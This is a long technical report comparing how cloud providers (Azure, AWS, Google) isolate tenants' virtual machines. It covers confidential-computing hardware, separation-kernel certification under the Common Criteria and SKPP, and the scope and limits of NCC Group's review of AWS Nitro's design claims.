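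Microsoft Azure has kept the basic structure that AWS abandoned when it replaced Xen. Its hypervisor, Hyper-V, divides a server into a root partition, which runs the host operating system, and other partitions, which run customers' guests. Microsoft's *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet* explains that the host has direct access to all the physical devices and offers virtual versions to the guests. The root partition is therefore a control domain, like Xen's Dom0.

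Microsoft's hypervisor may be quite small. A 2026 conference talk, *introducing mshv accelerator in qemu*, contrasts KVM, which is embedded in a host kernel, with Microsoft's "very thin layer", though the speaker was repeating colleagues' description. The root partition is the larger concern. Microsoft (2018) described it as a full Windows machine that can run ordinary programs such as a web browser. Azure uses a reduced version called Cloud Host, which Microsoft built to contain as little code as the job allows. Cloud Host is still Windows, and an attacker who controls it controls the software that serves every guest.

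Azure Boost is Microsoft's counterpart to the Nitro Cards. *Announcing the general availability of Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2023) describes three main security components. A field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits Microsoft can reconfigure, handles network and storage traffic. A separate processor running Linux carries out management operations for the control plane. A third chip, Cerberus, checks the firmware. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that this design puts Azure's control plane on different hardware from customers' guests.

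A former Azure engineer disputes how much of the management software moved. He joined the Azure Boost team in May 2023, according to *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars*, the first in a series of articles he wrote after Microsoft dismissed him. In *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars, Pt. 4*, he says that the software that manages virtual machines never ran on the card. One obstacle was that programs on the host called the hypervisor up to 10,000 times a second at peak. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft moved some control-plane services but not the virtual machine management. He has a grievance, and his knowledge ends with his departure, so his account cannot establish how the newest servers work. But it is specific, and he worked on the system.

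He also says that Windows maps each guest's memory into a process on the host, partly so that the host can save a guest to disk. Anyone who took over the host could then read every guest's memory. AWS, by contrast, says it keeps guests' memory out of even the hypervisor's address space. He adds that a web server on the host, which every guest can contact, kept unencrypted data from several tenants in the same areas of memory. In Rushby's terms, this shared memory is a shared object, and therefore a possible unintended channel between A and B.

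Microsoft limits management functions to authorized administrators who connect securely and have only the privileges they need. That is a much weaker commitment than AWS's statement that no login mechanism exists. The same former engineer writes in *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars, Pt. 5* that Microsoft came to rely on people fixing faults by hand on live systems.

### OpenHCL: moving device software into the guest

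Microsoft's other approach keeps device software on the main processor but gives each guest its own copy. *OpenHCL* (2024), a Microsoft engineering post, describes a layer that runs inside each virtual machine with higher privileges than the guest's operating system. It consists of a minimal Linux kernel and a program written in Rust, a language whose rules prevent most memory errors. The layer imitates devices for the guest and supplies drivers for Azure Boost, so customers can use the new hardware without changing their operating system. It can also hold secrets that the guest's operating system should not reach, such as the keys in a virtual trusted platform module.

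If B sends a malformed request that exploits a flaw in this device software, the older design would give B access to the root partition, which A also depends on. With OpenHCL, B would gain control of a layer that serves only B. To reach A, B would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in any services the host still offers. A has to trust an additional Linux kernel, but it is A's own copy and B has no direct access to it.

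OpenHCL is also the most open part of Azure's host. Microsoft released its source in October 2024 (Perezvargas 2024, *OpenHCL*). Microsoft says the wider OpenVMM project, which supplies the Rust code, has since attracted almost 100 contributors. The hypervisor and the Windows operating system in the root partition remain proprietary.

### Firecracker: fewer devices, same host

Firecracker, which AWS released as open source in 2018, reduces the amount of device software without special hardware. AWS built it for services such as Lambda, which run short programs for many customers. Its original design gave a guest little more than a network card, a disk, a socket for talking to the host, a serial console and a keyboard controller used only to shut the machine down. It omitted the graphics cards, USB controllers and floppy drives that a general emulator supports, and so avoided any flaws in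 the code for them.

Each guest has its own Firecracker process, which the Linux host restricts to a limited set of system calls. Like OpenHCL, Firecracker is written in Rust, which Wilhelm expects to prevent the large majority of the flaws that researchers had found in device programs written in C. The main difference is that exploiting a flaw in OpenHCL leaves B's owner inside B's virtual machine, whereas exploiting one in Firecracker puts them in a restricted process on the host, where they can next try to attack the host's kernel.

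Below Firecracker, the host still runs Linux with KVM and real device drivers on the main processor, and whoever administers that Linux system can log in to it. Anyone can read and modify Firecracker's code, but Wilhelm's objection still applies, because an attack through a flaw in KVM bypasses the device program.

### Confidential virtual machines

All the designs above are intended to make the host's software less likely to fail. A confidential virtual machine is meant to keep its data secret even if that software fails or is malicious. The hypervisor still allocates memory and decides when the guest runs, so it can always stop the guest, but the processor prevents it from reading the data in the guest's memory.

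Memory encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from reading a guest's data. AWS encrypts memory on all its servers with Graviton2 or newer processors, and on many with Intel and AMD processors. This helps protect the data if someone removes a memory module, but the processor still decrypts it for any software with permission to read it, including a hypervisor that controls the tables that map guest memory. To exclude the hypervisor, the processor also has to track which guest owns the data.

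*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) describes how AMD added this protection in stages. The first version of Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypted each guest's memory with a separate key, held by a security processor inside the AMD chip. If the hypervisor read A's memory, it saw only encrypted data, but it could still read A's registers whenever A stopped running. The second version encrypted the registers too. A malicious hypervisor could still tamper with memory it couldn't read, for instance by replacing a page with an older encrypted copy. The current version, SEV-SNP, adds a reverse map table, in which the processor records the owner of each page of physical memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to A's page or give it to B, the hardware checks the table and blocks the attempt.

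Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) rely more on software. A firmware component called the TDX Module runs beneath the hypervisor, tracks who owns each page and handles every sensitive request. AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine occupies the same position, but Intel writes the TDX Module. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also uses a firmware monitor beneath the provider's hypervisor. The processor checks each memory access against a table that records which part of the system owns that memory, and the monitor manages the protected guests' stage-two tables. CCA is at an earlier stage in the cloud. Microsoft reports that initial support in OpenHCL is complete and that further work is under way.

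A dishonest provider could start an ordinary guest and call it confidential, so customers use attestation to check that the protection is real. On an AMD server, the security processor measures A's initial memory at launch and signs the result with a key unique to that chip. A's owner checks the signature against AMD's certificate, compares the measurement with the expected one, and only then sends A its encryption keys. TDX works similarly, with a certificate chain that leads back to Intel.

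Trust therefore moves to the processor maker, whose firmware can also have flaws. Weerasena and colleagues describe a Google security review of TDX that identified 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed 10 flaws. They also built a formal model of SEV to check its security properties, and one of the three authors was an AMD employee. They based the model on AMD's specification, so a proof about the model applies to the design but doesn't show whether the chip and its firmware follow it.

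The provider's own code also tends to end up back in the trusted computing base. A confidential guest normally exchanges data with devices through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that it shares with the host. Copying every block in or out of the buffer slows the guest down. *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2025) describes a remedy that Microsoft has in preview. The newest Azure Boost hardware proves its identity to the guest, then reads and writes the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted connection. This is faster, but the guest has to trust a Microsoft device.

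OpenHCL raises the same issue, because the guest must trust it with its data. It runs inside the protected area and handles the details of confidential computing for older operating systems that can't run as confidential guests on their own. Attestation and public source code make OpenHCL easier to check than a private hypervisor. Microsoft says the performance overhead for TDX guests on demanding processor and memory work has fallen from about 3% to 1%.

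### Whether the provider must be trusted

AWS argues that most customers do not need this extra layer because Nitro already provides what they want from it. AWS's *Confidential computing* defines confidential computing as the use of specialized hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing, and treats protection from the cloud operator as the most important part. Nitro fits that definition, since AWS says its staff have no mechanism for reading a guest's memory. Microsoft's definition is stricter and requires protecting a workload from other system software, including the hypervisor. An ordinary Nitro guest does not meet this definition because the software that controls its stage-two tables could expose its memory.

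AWS's practical case is stronger than its definition. Nitro's protection applies to every guest by default, with no code changes, so a customer cannot forget to turn it on. AWS also offers SEV-SNP on some machines for customers who want both kinds of protection. Repair is sometimes easier too, because AWS can replace a faulty hypervisor while guests keep running, whereas a flaw in a processor's circuits may last until someone replaces the processor.

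A customer who relies on Nitro still has to trust AWS, both to have built what it describes and to keep running it. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument against designs that require this trust. Traditional systems give the software that manages a resource access to it as well. A hypervisor has to decide how much memory a virtual machine gets, but it doesn't need to read that memory. If those two powers are separated, a customer can let the provider manage the machine without trusting it with the contents.

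Tyche, their open-source prototype, shows that this separation doesn't require a confidential-computing processor. This small monitor runs beneath all other software and uses the ordinary virtualization features of an Intel processor. The provider's hypervisor becomes one more compartment and can access only the memory it has explicit permission to use. In one test, Ghosn and colleagues ran a language model for a user, a model owner and a cloud provider who did not trust one another. The model ran 2% slower than on ordinary Linux. Tyche's threat model assumes correct hardware and excludes physical attacks, so it only partly covers a provider that tampers with its own servers.

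The disagreement is about who vouches for the host. AWS's attestation can show a customer which software is running in a guest or enclave, but AWS's own system signs the result, so it gives little assurance to a customer who worries that AWS is dishonest or compromised. With SEV-SNP, the signature comes from AMD, which does not run the server. The customer already relied on AMD's processor to enforce the stage-two tables, so they must now also trust the chip's security firmware and signing keys, but not another company. AWS designs the processor in its Graviton servers, so a confidential guest on one would still depend on AWS.

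AWS's argument is reasonable for a tenant worried about another customer's virtual machine or a curious AWS employee. It is weaker for a tenant worried about a state that might compromise AWS itself. Independent hardware is most useful in that case, but AWS still physically holds the servers, and physical attacks can defeat some confidential-computing hardware.

### Changes to the trusted computing base

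The table compares each design with an older Xen server that has a Dom0 control domain. For confidential guests, "removes" applies only to the secrecy and integrity of their data, because the hypervisor can still stop them from running.

| Design | Removes | Adds | Provider software still trusted on the main processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro, without the Isolation Engine | Dom0 and its device models | Firmware on the Nitro Cards and Security Chip | Reduced KVM-based hypervisor |
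| Google KVM with Titanium | QEMU; most network and storage handling | Titan chip; adapter and offload firmware | Linux kernel with KVM; Google's device program |
| Hyper-V with Azure Boost | Much of the host's network and storage handling | Azure Boost's Linux system and reconfigurable chip; Cerberus | Hypervisor; Windows in the root partition |
| OpenHCL in an ordinary guest | Device software shared between guests | A small Linux kernel and Rust program in each guest | Hypervisor; Windows in the root partition |
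| Firecracker | Most emulated devices | A small Rust process for each guest | Linux kernel with KVM and device drivers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, host system and operators | AMD's security processor, firmware and keys | OpenHCL or similar, where the guest uses it |
| Intel TDX | Hypervisor, host system and operators | TDX Module, its loader and Intel's keys | OpenHCL or similar, where the guest uses it |
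| Arm CCA | Hypervisor, host system and operators | Firmware monitor and the chip maker's keys | OpenHCL or similar, where the guest uses it |

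## Certification: what evaluators demanded of separation kernels and of commercial hypervisors

Customers cannot read most of the code that isolates their guests, so they depend on outsiders who can, most formally through certification. The evaluators of separation kernels had the source code and tried to break the isolation. Most of the approvals that cloud providers advertise come instead from auditors, who mainly check how a company runs its service.

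### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor starts by writing a security target, which identifies the exact version of the product and lists the threats it should resist, the functions it provides and the conditions it depends on. The vendor can write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements that a government or industry group wrote for one kind of product. The SKPP is a protection profile for separation kernels.

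The vendor then gives an approved laboratory its evidence, which includes design documents, manuals, test results and, from EAL4 upwards, source code. The laboratory checks the evidence against each requirement, reruns the vendor's tests and looks for ways to break the product. A government body supervises the work and issues the certificate. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) manages. At EAL5 and above, the NSA also takes part in the evaluation, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020).

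The evaluation assurance level describes how deeply the laboratory examined the product. EAL1 involves little more than testing the product against its documentation. At EAL4 the laboratory studies the design and a sample of the source code. EAL5 requires a semiformal design, written in a restricted notation with defined meanings. In recent versions of the standard, EAL6 adds a mathematical model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification. A plus sign means that the vendor met some extra requirements. A vendor can earn a high level even for a security target with modest claims or many assumptions.

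The standard's hardest attack test, AVA_VAN.5, requires a product to resist attackers with "high" attack potential, which is less demanding than it sounds. Under version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology, the laboratory gives each possible attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would need. An attack that scores 25 points or more is "beyond high", and a product can pass even if that attack would work. More than six months of effort adds 19 points and a team of experts from several fields adds 8, so an attack that needs both scores 27 and would not prevent certification. By comparison, RAND's SL5 assumes 1,000 people working for several years.

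### What the SKPP required

The NSA began planning the SKPP in 2003 and assigned a small team from the MITRE Corporation and the Naval Postgraduate School to write it. The work took four years, according to the team's own account, *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010). The SKPP was the US government's first product profile for "high robustness". *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system with trusted computing measures* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) describes this grade as suitable against nation-state attackers.

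Vendors had to supply a formal model of the policy their kernel enforced. The profile calls the kernel's compartments partitions, and its policy uses two tables. A short one, P2P, lists which partitions may exchange information. A longer one, S2R, lists which programs may read or write which resources, such as a region of memory. In the original draft, a program x could use a resource r in mode m (read or write) only if both tables agreed:

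ALLOWED(x, r, m) = (x, r, m) ∈ S2R and (part(x), part(r), m) ∈ P2P

Here part(x) is the partition that contains x. Suppose someone configuring the two-guest server mistakenly lets a program in B read a buffer in A. The mistake is in the long table, and the short table still blocks the read. A security officer could therefore check the short table and know the worst that errors in the long one could do.

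The published rule is weaker than the original because some vendors wanted to enforce only one of the tables, and the NSA wanted rules closer to those of other operating systems. It lets a vendor enforce the long table alone, so an entry there can permit a flow that the short table forbids. Levin and colleagues call this rule more complicated and less restrictive than their original, and suggest that vendors use the original as the default.

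The vendor also had to connect the policy model to the code through a functional specification, a high-level design and a low-level design, each more detailed than the last. For each neighbouring pair, it had to show that the more detailed description implemented the more abstract one completely and correctly. The low-level design had to be precise enough that two programmers working from it would write equivalent code. But the Information Assurance Directorate demanded formal proof only where both descriptions were formal, which in practice meant between the policy model and a formal version of the functional specification. A structured argument was enough for the more detailed levels. The profile therefore did not require a proof about the code itself, of the kind that the developers of another kernel, seL4, later produced for theirs.

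Other requirements dealt with what such an argument could miss:

- **Simplicity.** The vendor had to justify any unused code and any module irrelevant to security. Evaluators had to confirm that the modules were simple enough to analyse.
- **Covert channels.** The vendor had to search systematically for hidden signalling paths between partitions and estimate the capacity of each in the worst case. The NSA then tested some of the results.
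- **Attack.** The NSA had to carry out its own vulnerability analysis and penetration tests, in addition to the laboratory's.
- **Hardware.** The evaluated product included the machine that the kernel ran on. The vendor had to specify every interface of that machine, even those the kernel did not use, and test each hardware feature on which the isolation depended.

The profile did not cover whether a customer had configured the kernel sensibly. A kernel could meet every requirement and still enforce a configuration table that let one partition read another's keys. The Information Assurance Directorate warned that conformance alone did not give enough confidence to protect national security information in a larger system.

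### The INTEGRITY-178B evaluation

Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B was the first operating system to pass an evaluation at the high-robustness level. Evaluation of its source code began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008). A laboratory at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) finished its work in April 2008, and the NSA completed its attack tests that August. NIAP's validation report, *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), describes the evaluation and its limits.

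The evaluation covered one version of the kernel on one model of plug-in card, which had a single-core PowerPC 750CXe processor. The card's security depended on the chassis only for power. The kernel had no device drivers. A system architect listed every partition, its resources and its permitted communications in a fixed configuration file. The product was a modern system of the same kind as the Malvern kernel, and was about as different from a cloud server as that kernel was.

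Green Hills had automated all its tests and measured their code coverage to ensure that they exercised every instruction and every branch. SAIC's evaluators reran the whole suite, read the tests' source code, and added only a few tests of their own, mostly on the tools that customers use to configure and install the kernel. Many of the SKPP's requirements were so new that SAIC had to invent methods for checking them, which the government's validators then approved. The validators formed a panel three times during the evaluation to examine the findings in detail.

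The NSA's team then attacked the installed product with the same kinds of tools the laboratory had used and some the agency had built. It concluded that the kernel resisted attackers with high attack potential. This evidence is unusual because few organizations know more about breaking into computers. But NIAP published no account of which attacks the team tried or how long it spent on them, and the detailed evaluation report is proprietary.

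People usually describe the result as EAL6+. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), issued for a newer version of the kernel on the same card, uses that label. In 2008, however, SAIC found that the product did not technically satisfy any assurance level. The SKPP combined requirements from EAL6 and EAL7 with others written or modified for the profile, so no standard level matched it. "EAL6+" is reasonable shorthand for the depth of the examination.

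Covert channels are the evaluation's main limit for a comparison with the cloud. The validators found that the kernel could eliminate most of them and reduce the capacity of the rest to any desired level, with some loss of speed. A customer who needed a specific numerical limit would have to do further analysis, using information that Green Hills supplied only under contract. The security target also included the assumption that any program able to use a remaining covert channel could be trusted not to. An aircraft manufacturer can choose programs that fit this assumption, but a cloud provider can't because it runs strangers' programs. Even this evaluation therefore did not establish that two mutually hostile tenants could safely share the processor.

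The security target also assumed adequate physical security, trustworthy administrators and a correct configuration. The certificate did not cover other processors or any device driver that ran with the kernel's privileges.

### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The Information Assurance Directorate's profile lasted just over four years, until NIAP archived it on 1 September 2011. The notice in NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the decision to difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when evaluators applied the profile to "complex commodity platforms". One of its three supporting documents was about separation kernels on ordinary workstations.

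The hardware requirements illustrate the difficulty. A vendor can specify and test every interface of a small card, but a workstation has a far more complicated processor, several kinds of firmware, and devices from many manufacturers, any of which may change in the next model. A cloud server has the same problem on a larger scale, so the NSA's reasons for giving up also apply to certifying one this way.

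Markus Jastroch, a spokesman for the German kernel vendor SYSGO, gave Aviation Today two further reasons. He said NIAP had come to think that security at high levels depended heavily on where a product was installed, which evaluators could not know in advance, and that a product needed continuing maintenance after it first met the requirements. SYSGO competes with Green Hills, but both reasons are consistent with the NSA's notice.

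The NSA still called separation kernels a sound choice for security-critical systems and told developers to keep consulting the SKPP. But it stopped supporting the certification of operating systems on their own, and would instead examine the evidence for a complete system in its setting.

### Separation kernels with current certificates

SYSGO's own kernel, PikeOS, has a current certificate from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). BSI's *PikeOS Separation Kernel Version 5.1.3* (2022) certifies it at EAL5+, including the AVA_VAN.5 attack test. SYSGO wrote its own security target because the SKPP had been retired. certMILS's *White Paper MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* describes a European project to draft a replacement, but the PikeOS certificate does not claim conformance to any protection profile.

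The laboratory, atsec, reran SYSGO's tests, which covered nearly all the code. Up to 2.2% of the tests failed on some platforms, but atsec found that none of the failures affected the security functions under evaluation. It then wrote its own attacks. Some sent handmade messages directly to the kernel's interfaces, because SYSGO's libraries would have produced only well-formed ones. The laboratory ran the attacks on a PowerPC board, and SYSGO ran them on Arm and Intel-compatible machines and sent atsec the logs. No attack within the "high" range succeeded.

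This certificate covers much more modern processors than the INTEGRITY-178B one, including the 64-bit x86 family found in most cloud servers, but it assumes that the hardware and firmware work correctly and have no undocumented effects on security. BSI warns that PikeOS cannot guarantee that imperfect hardware has no covert channels, and leaves the customer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SYSGO and BSI moved most of the hardware out of the evaluation and so avoided the problem that defeated the SKPP.

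BSI has also certified PikeOS for particular processors from the chipmaker NXP, in *PikeOS Separation Kernel v5.1.3 for the NXP LS 1023A/LS1043A Processor* (2023). BSI's *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, Version CC 1.0.2* (2026) gives another German kernel a less rigorous certification, EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.3, which is two levels below the hardest attack test. BSI issued this certificate under the European Union's new certification scheme, and the developer, Kernkonzept, expects EU-wide recognition to end the need for separate national procedures.

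The main international recognition arrangement covers the PikeOS evaluation only up to EAL2, and a European one covers it up to EAL4. Foreign governments may trust the work done above those levels but don't have to accept it.

### ESXi, Hyper-V and Android's pKVM

Two of the most widely used commercial hypervisors, VMware's ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V, have also undergone Common Criteria evaluation. Canada's scheme certified several VMware releases at EAL4+, and BSI certified Hyper-V in Windows Server 2008 at the same level. The laboratories read only part of the isolation code closely and tested it against attackers well below the "high" grade.

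NIAP has since stopped using assurance levels for such products and written a protection profile for virtualization, which Microsoft has used for later versions of Hyper-V. The profile directly requires isolation. For example, guests may share data only through channels an administrator has configured, and the hypervisor must clear memory before giving it to another guest. But the laboratory mostly tests these functions from outside and searches public sources for known flaws. It doesn't have to read the source code, so a subtle error in the code that fills the stage-two tables could easily go undetected. A certificate for Windows Server also doesn't cover Azure's hosts, which run the reduced Cloud Host system.

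The deepest recent evaluation of a widely deployed hypervisor was of protected KVM (pKVM), which isolates virtual machines on Android devices, including from Android's own Linux kernel. In August 2025 it achieved Level 5, the highest level in the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP), a scheme for connected devices that builds on the Common Criteria. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* reports that the testing laboratory DEKRA evaluated it and that Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the attack test that PikeOS passed. DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* quotes Google vice-president Dave Kleidermacher on the result. He had argued for small, evaluable kernels while at Green Hills.

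pKVM's structure is close to that of the newest cloud designs. A small privileged layer controls access to memory, and a large Linux kernel above it manages the machine but can't read protected guests. The evaluation shows that such a layer can pass a demanding attack test in a mass-market product. It doesn't cover Google Cloud, where KVM remains inside a fully trusted Linux kernel. pKVM also runs on phones, which have one owner each, while a server may run code from dozens of unrelated customers at once.

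### What AWS's authorizations examine

AWS appears to have no Common Criteria certificate for the Nitro Hypervisor. NCC Group's review of the Nitro architecture was much less demanding than an evaluation at EAL5 or above. AWS's formal approvals cover its cloud services as a whole.

The best-known cloud security assessment is FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services. AWS's GovCloud regions, which it built for government customers, are authorized at FedRAMP High. An independent assessor checks about 400 controls, such as staff screening, access rights, logging and incident handling. Some controls concern isolation, and the required penetration tests include attempts to cross from one tenant to another, but the assessor does not analyse the hypervisor's source code. FedRAMP takes its controls from a government catalogue that includes covert-channel analysis, but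 the High baseline omits that control.

The Defense Department adds its own impact levels for more sensitive data. GovCloud is approved up to level 5, and a separate AWS region handles secret data at level 6. The department's 2017 rules for level 5 required physical separation from any tenant outside the federal government. The department did not want to rely on a hypervisor for that separation, regardless of what assessors had concluded about hypervisors.

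Two other approvals come from auditors. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Germany's C5 is a similar attestation for cloud services, based on a catalogue that BSI wrote. BSI also oversaw the evaluation of PikeOS, in which a laboratory studied the code and attacked the kernel. C5 auditors instead check that the cloud provider follows its stated procedures, including its documented approach to separating customers' data.

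These audits are still useful because they examine the trustworthiness of staff and the adequacy of physical security, both of which NIAP and BSI assumed in the kernel evaluations. On a Nitro server, isolation also depends on who can approve a software update and who can enter the data centre, and an auditor can check both. AWS's customers have regular outside evidence about those procedures but little from certification about the isolation code, whereas customers of INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS have certification evidence about the code but little outside evidence about procedures.

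| Evidence | INTEGRITY-178B | PikeOS 5.1.3 | ESXi and Hyper-V | Android pKVM | AWS cloud authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | SKPP, usually called EAL6+ | SYSGO's own target, EAL5+ | EAL4+ for older versions; NIAP's virtualization profile for newer Hyper-V | SESIP Level 5 | FedRAMP High, Defense Department levels, SOC 2, C5 |
| Main subject | Isolation code and hardware | Isolation code | Isolation functions, with some code at EAL4+ | Isolation code | Procedures and service controls |
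| Formal policy model | Required | Not required at EAL5 | Not required | Not mentioned by Google | Not required |
| Attack testing | Laboratory and NSA, "high" | Laboratory, "high" | Laboratory, below "high" | Laboratory, "high" | Penetration tests of the service |
| Covert channels | Vendor's analysis, checked by the NSA | Remaining risk left to the customer | No dedicated analysis | Not mentioned by Google | No dedicated analysis |
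| Hardware | One named card and processor | Assumed to work correctly | Assumed to work correctly | Phones and similar devices | Data centres, mainly their physical security |
| Updates | New version needs maintenance or re-evaluation | Valid until September 2027 for one version | Tied to the evaluated version | Tied to the evaluated version | Repeated audits while the software changes |

### Certified versions and continuous patching

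A certificate applies to one version of a product, but attackers keep learning new methods. No evaluator in 2008 could have tested INTEGRITY-178B against Spectre, the family of processor flaws announced in 2018. Jastroch told Aviation Today in 2020 that, to SYSGO's knowledge, nobody had maintained the SKPP certificates since 2011, so any flaw found since then was still present in the certified versions.

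Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, called that "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said customers did not have to use the old version, because Green Hills developed the certified code further and gave them updated evidence to the same standard. He added that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178. The lack of entries is weaker evidence of security for a kernel that few outsiders can obtain than it would be for Linux. The updated evidence matters more, but it goes to individual customers, and no public scheme validates it.

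Certification allowed some change. The SKPP required a plan for maintaining the rating, and according to sec-certs, a database of certificates, a July 2009 update extended the INTEGRITY-178B certificate to a processor card for the Joint Strike Fighter. But the next full certificate, for a new version on the original card, came more than two years after the first. AWS, by contrast, can replace the hypervisor on its running servers without waiting for an evaluator.

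Because certification results age, BSI limited the PikeOS certificate to five years and recommends reassessment about once a year for customers who need current results. SYSGO also sends out quarterly security bulletins, according to its *Security Certification*. When SYSGO repairs a flaw, a customer may still have to choose between the certified version, which has the flaw, and the repaired version, which has no certificate yet. BSI advises the customer to ask for recertification and meanwhile decide whether to install the patch anyway.

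The choice between patching quickly and keeping a certified version unchanged is easier for a cloud host. Its tenants can attack from inside, flaws in its large software base regularly become public, and leaving a known flaw open for months would be reckless. Quick patches are more useful to most customers than a certificate for an older version of the hypervisor. But they do little against a state that holds zero-days, some of which a deep evaluation might have found before release.

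The conflict is smaller if the code that enforces isolation is small and seldom changes. The provider can then patch the drivers and management software above it every week, while evaluators examine only the isolation code. The pKVM certificate suggests that this is practical for phones. Among the cloud designs, the Nitro Isolation Engine is the obvious candidate for such an evaluation.

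## Outside reviews of Nitro's isolation claims

AWS keeps the Nitro Hypervisor's source code private and appears to have no Common Criteria certificate for it, so independent evidence about Nitro comes mainly from security firms, two of which have published substantial work. NCC Group, a British consultancy, reviewed Nitro's design at AWS's request. Trail of Bits studied Nitro Enclaves on its own initiative.

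Neither firm set out to test the boundary between tenants. NCC Group examined operator access, meaning whether an AWS employee could use the company's own tools to read guest A's keys. Tenant isolation involves a different attacker, the owner of guest B, who has no administrative tools and has to attack the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards or the processor the guests share. A provider can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might lock every employee out of its servers and still have a serious flaw in its hypervisor.

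### NCC Group's review of the design

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022, and the work ran into the first quarter of 2023. John Redford and Xiang Wen Kuan prepared the report, which Redford announced on 3 May 2023 in *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). The French edition, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), describes the scope and method in detail.

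The review centred on Nitro's administrative API, the fixed set of commands that AWS operators use to maintain a server. It also covered how AWS develops and deploys that API, which employees may use it, and whether the design contains or needs any other way into a server. The reviewers considered what operators, Nitro's developers and other employees, including those who assign roles, could do.

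All the evidence came from AWS. The reviewers interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and saw more material over screen sharing. They also read internal documents on Nitro's trusted computing base, its threat models and the pipeline that deploys its software. The documents stayed on an AWS system, the reviewers made no copies, and parts of the pipeline document were blacked out. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of any component in depth.

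They also excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and the software on them, which together make up nearly everything that B's owner would attack. Physical security and a general assessment of EC2's control services were also out of scope. Redford and Kuan add that NCC Group cannot vouch that what AWS told it was accurate or that the implementation matches the design. Their findings give no assurance about later technical changes, or about policy changes that AWS makes voluntarily or under compulsion.

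Within those limits, they found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims.

### The seven claims

AWS supplied seven claims about its production servers, and the reviewers concluded that the architecture fully supports each one.

| AWS's claim | What the reviewers found in the design | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No employee can log in to a host | No shell or similar interface, and no way to enable or install one | Whether real servers match the design |
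| 2. No administrative API can access customer content on a host | No command reads content, moves it somewhere readable or weakens its protection | Errors in the code that carries out the commands |
| 3. No employee can access content on a host's local storage or on encrypted network volumes | AWS encrypts all local storage, and no command exposes its contents | Unencrypted network volumes, which customers can still choose |
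| 4. No employee can access encrypted data sent over the network | Suitable algorithms, and hardware protection for the keys | Errors in the encryption software |
| 5. The APIs always require authentication and authorization | Every request needs a short-lived token that covers only certain resources | A thief could use a stolen token, within its limits, until it expired |
| 6. AWS always logs access to the APIs | Every attempt, including failures, goes immediately to a dedicated log that AWS monitors | Nitro's own development team manages the log |
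| 7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can deploy code directly | Integrity checks that begin at manufacture, and controlled development procedures | Flaws in software that AWS has tested and signed |

All seven claims could be true while B reads A's keys. Suppose B's owner finds an error in the hypervisor code that fills the stage-two translation tables, and uses it to map a page of A's memory into B. No employee has logged in, called an API or accessed A's storage, so the first six claims still hold, and the API log has no record of the attack. The faulty hypervisor passed AWS's tests and has a valid signature, so the seventh holds too.

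The review is better evidence about what operators can do. According to Redford and Kuan, the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing security, whereas Google keeps an emergency login for its production machines. Operators also cannot install a special patch on one server or move a guest's data to another environment. To hide a routine login tool from the reviewers, several senior engineers would have had to give the same false account, which is possible but seems unlikely for a tool that many staff would have known about.

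Quotas limit how many resources an operator can affect in a given period, so the reviewers compare the effect of a malicious compromise to that of a small hardware failure. This comparison works for an operator who shuts down guests, since customers already have to plan for failed machines. It doesn't work for theft, because restarting a guest doesn't make a copied key secret again.

Some of Redford and Kuan's reasoning depends on incentives. They argue that AWS's employees have no reason to hold access to customer data, and that AWS's business would suffer if they did. That is fair for ordinary employees, but someone recruited or threatened by an intelligence service has other motives. The same argument supports their boldest finding, on the seventh claim, that nobody could insert unauthorized functions even with the access of an operator or a Nitro developer. They based that finding on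 an account of AWS's procedures and did not try to get a malicious change through the pipeline. They do report that the monitoring is regularly tested and works well, but AWS's own attack team ran those tests.

### How AWS has described the result

In AWS's first announcement, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes NCC Group's conclusion with its main qualification, the opening words "As a matter of design". He then writes that the report "validates" the seven statements about AWS's production hosts. NCC Group strongly endorsed the seven claims as a matter of architecture, but it declined to say whether the hosts follow that architecture. The post also describes how the hypervisor and Nitro Enclaves protect customers, although the hypervisor was out of scope and none of the seven claims concerns enclaves.

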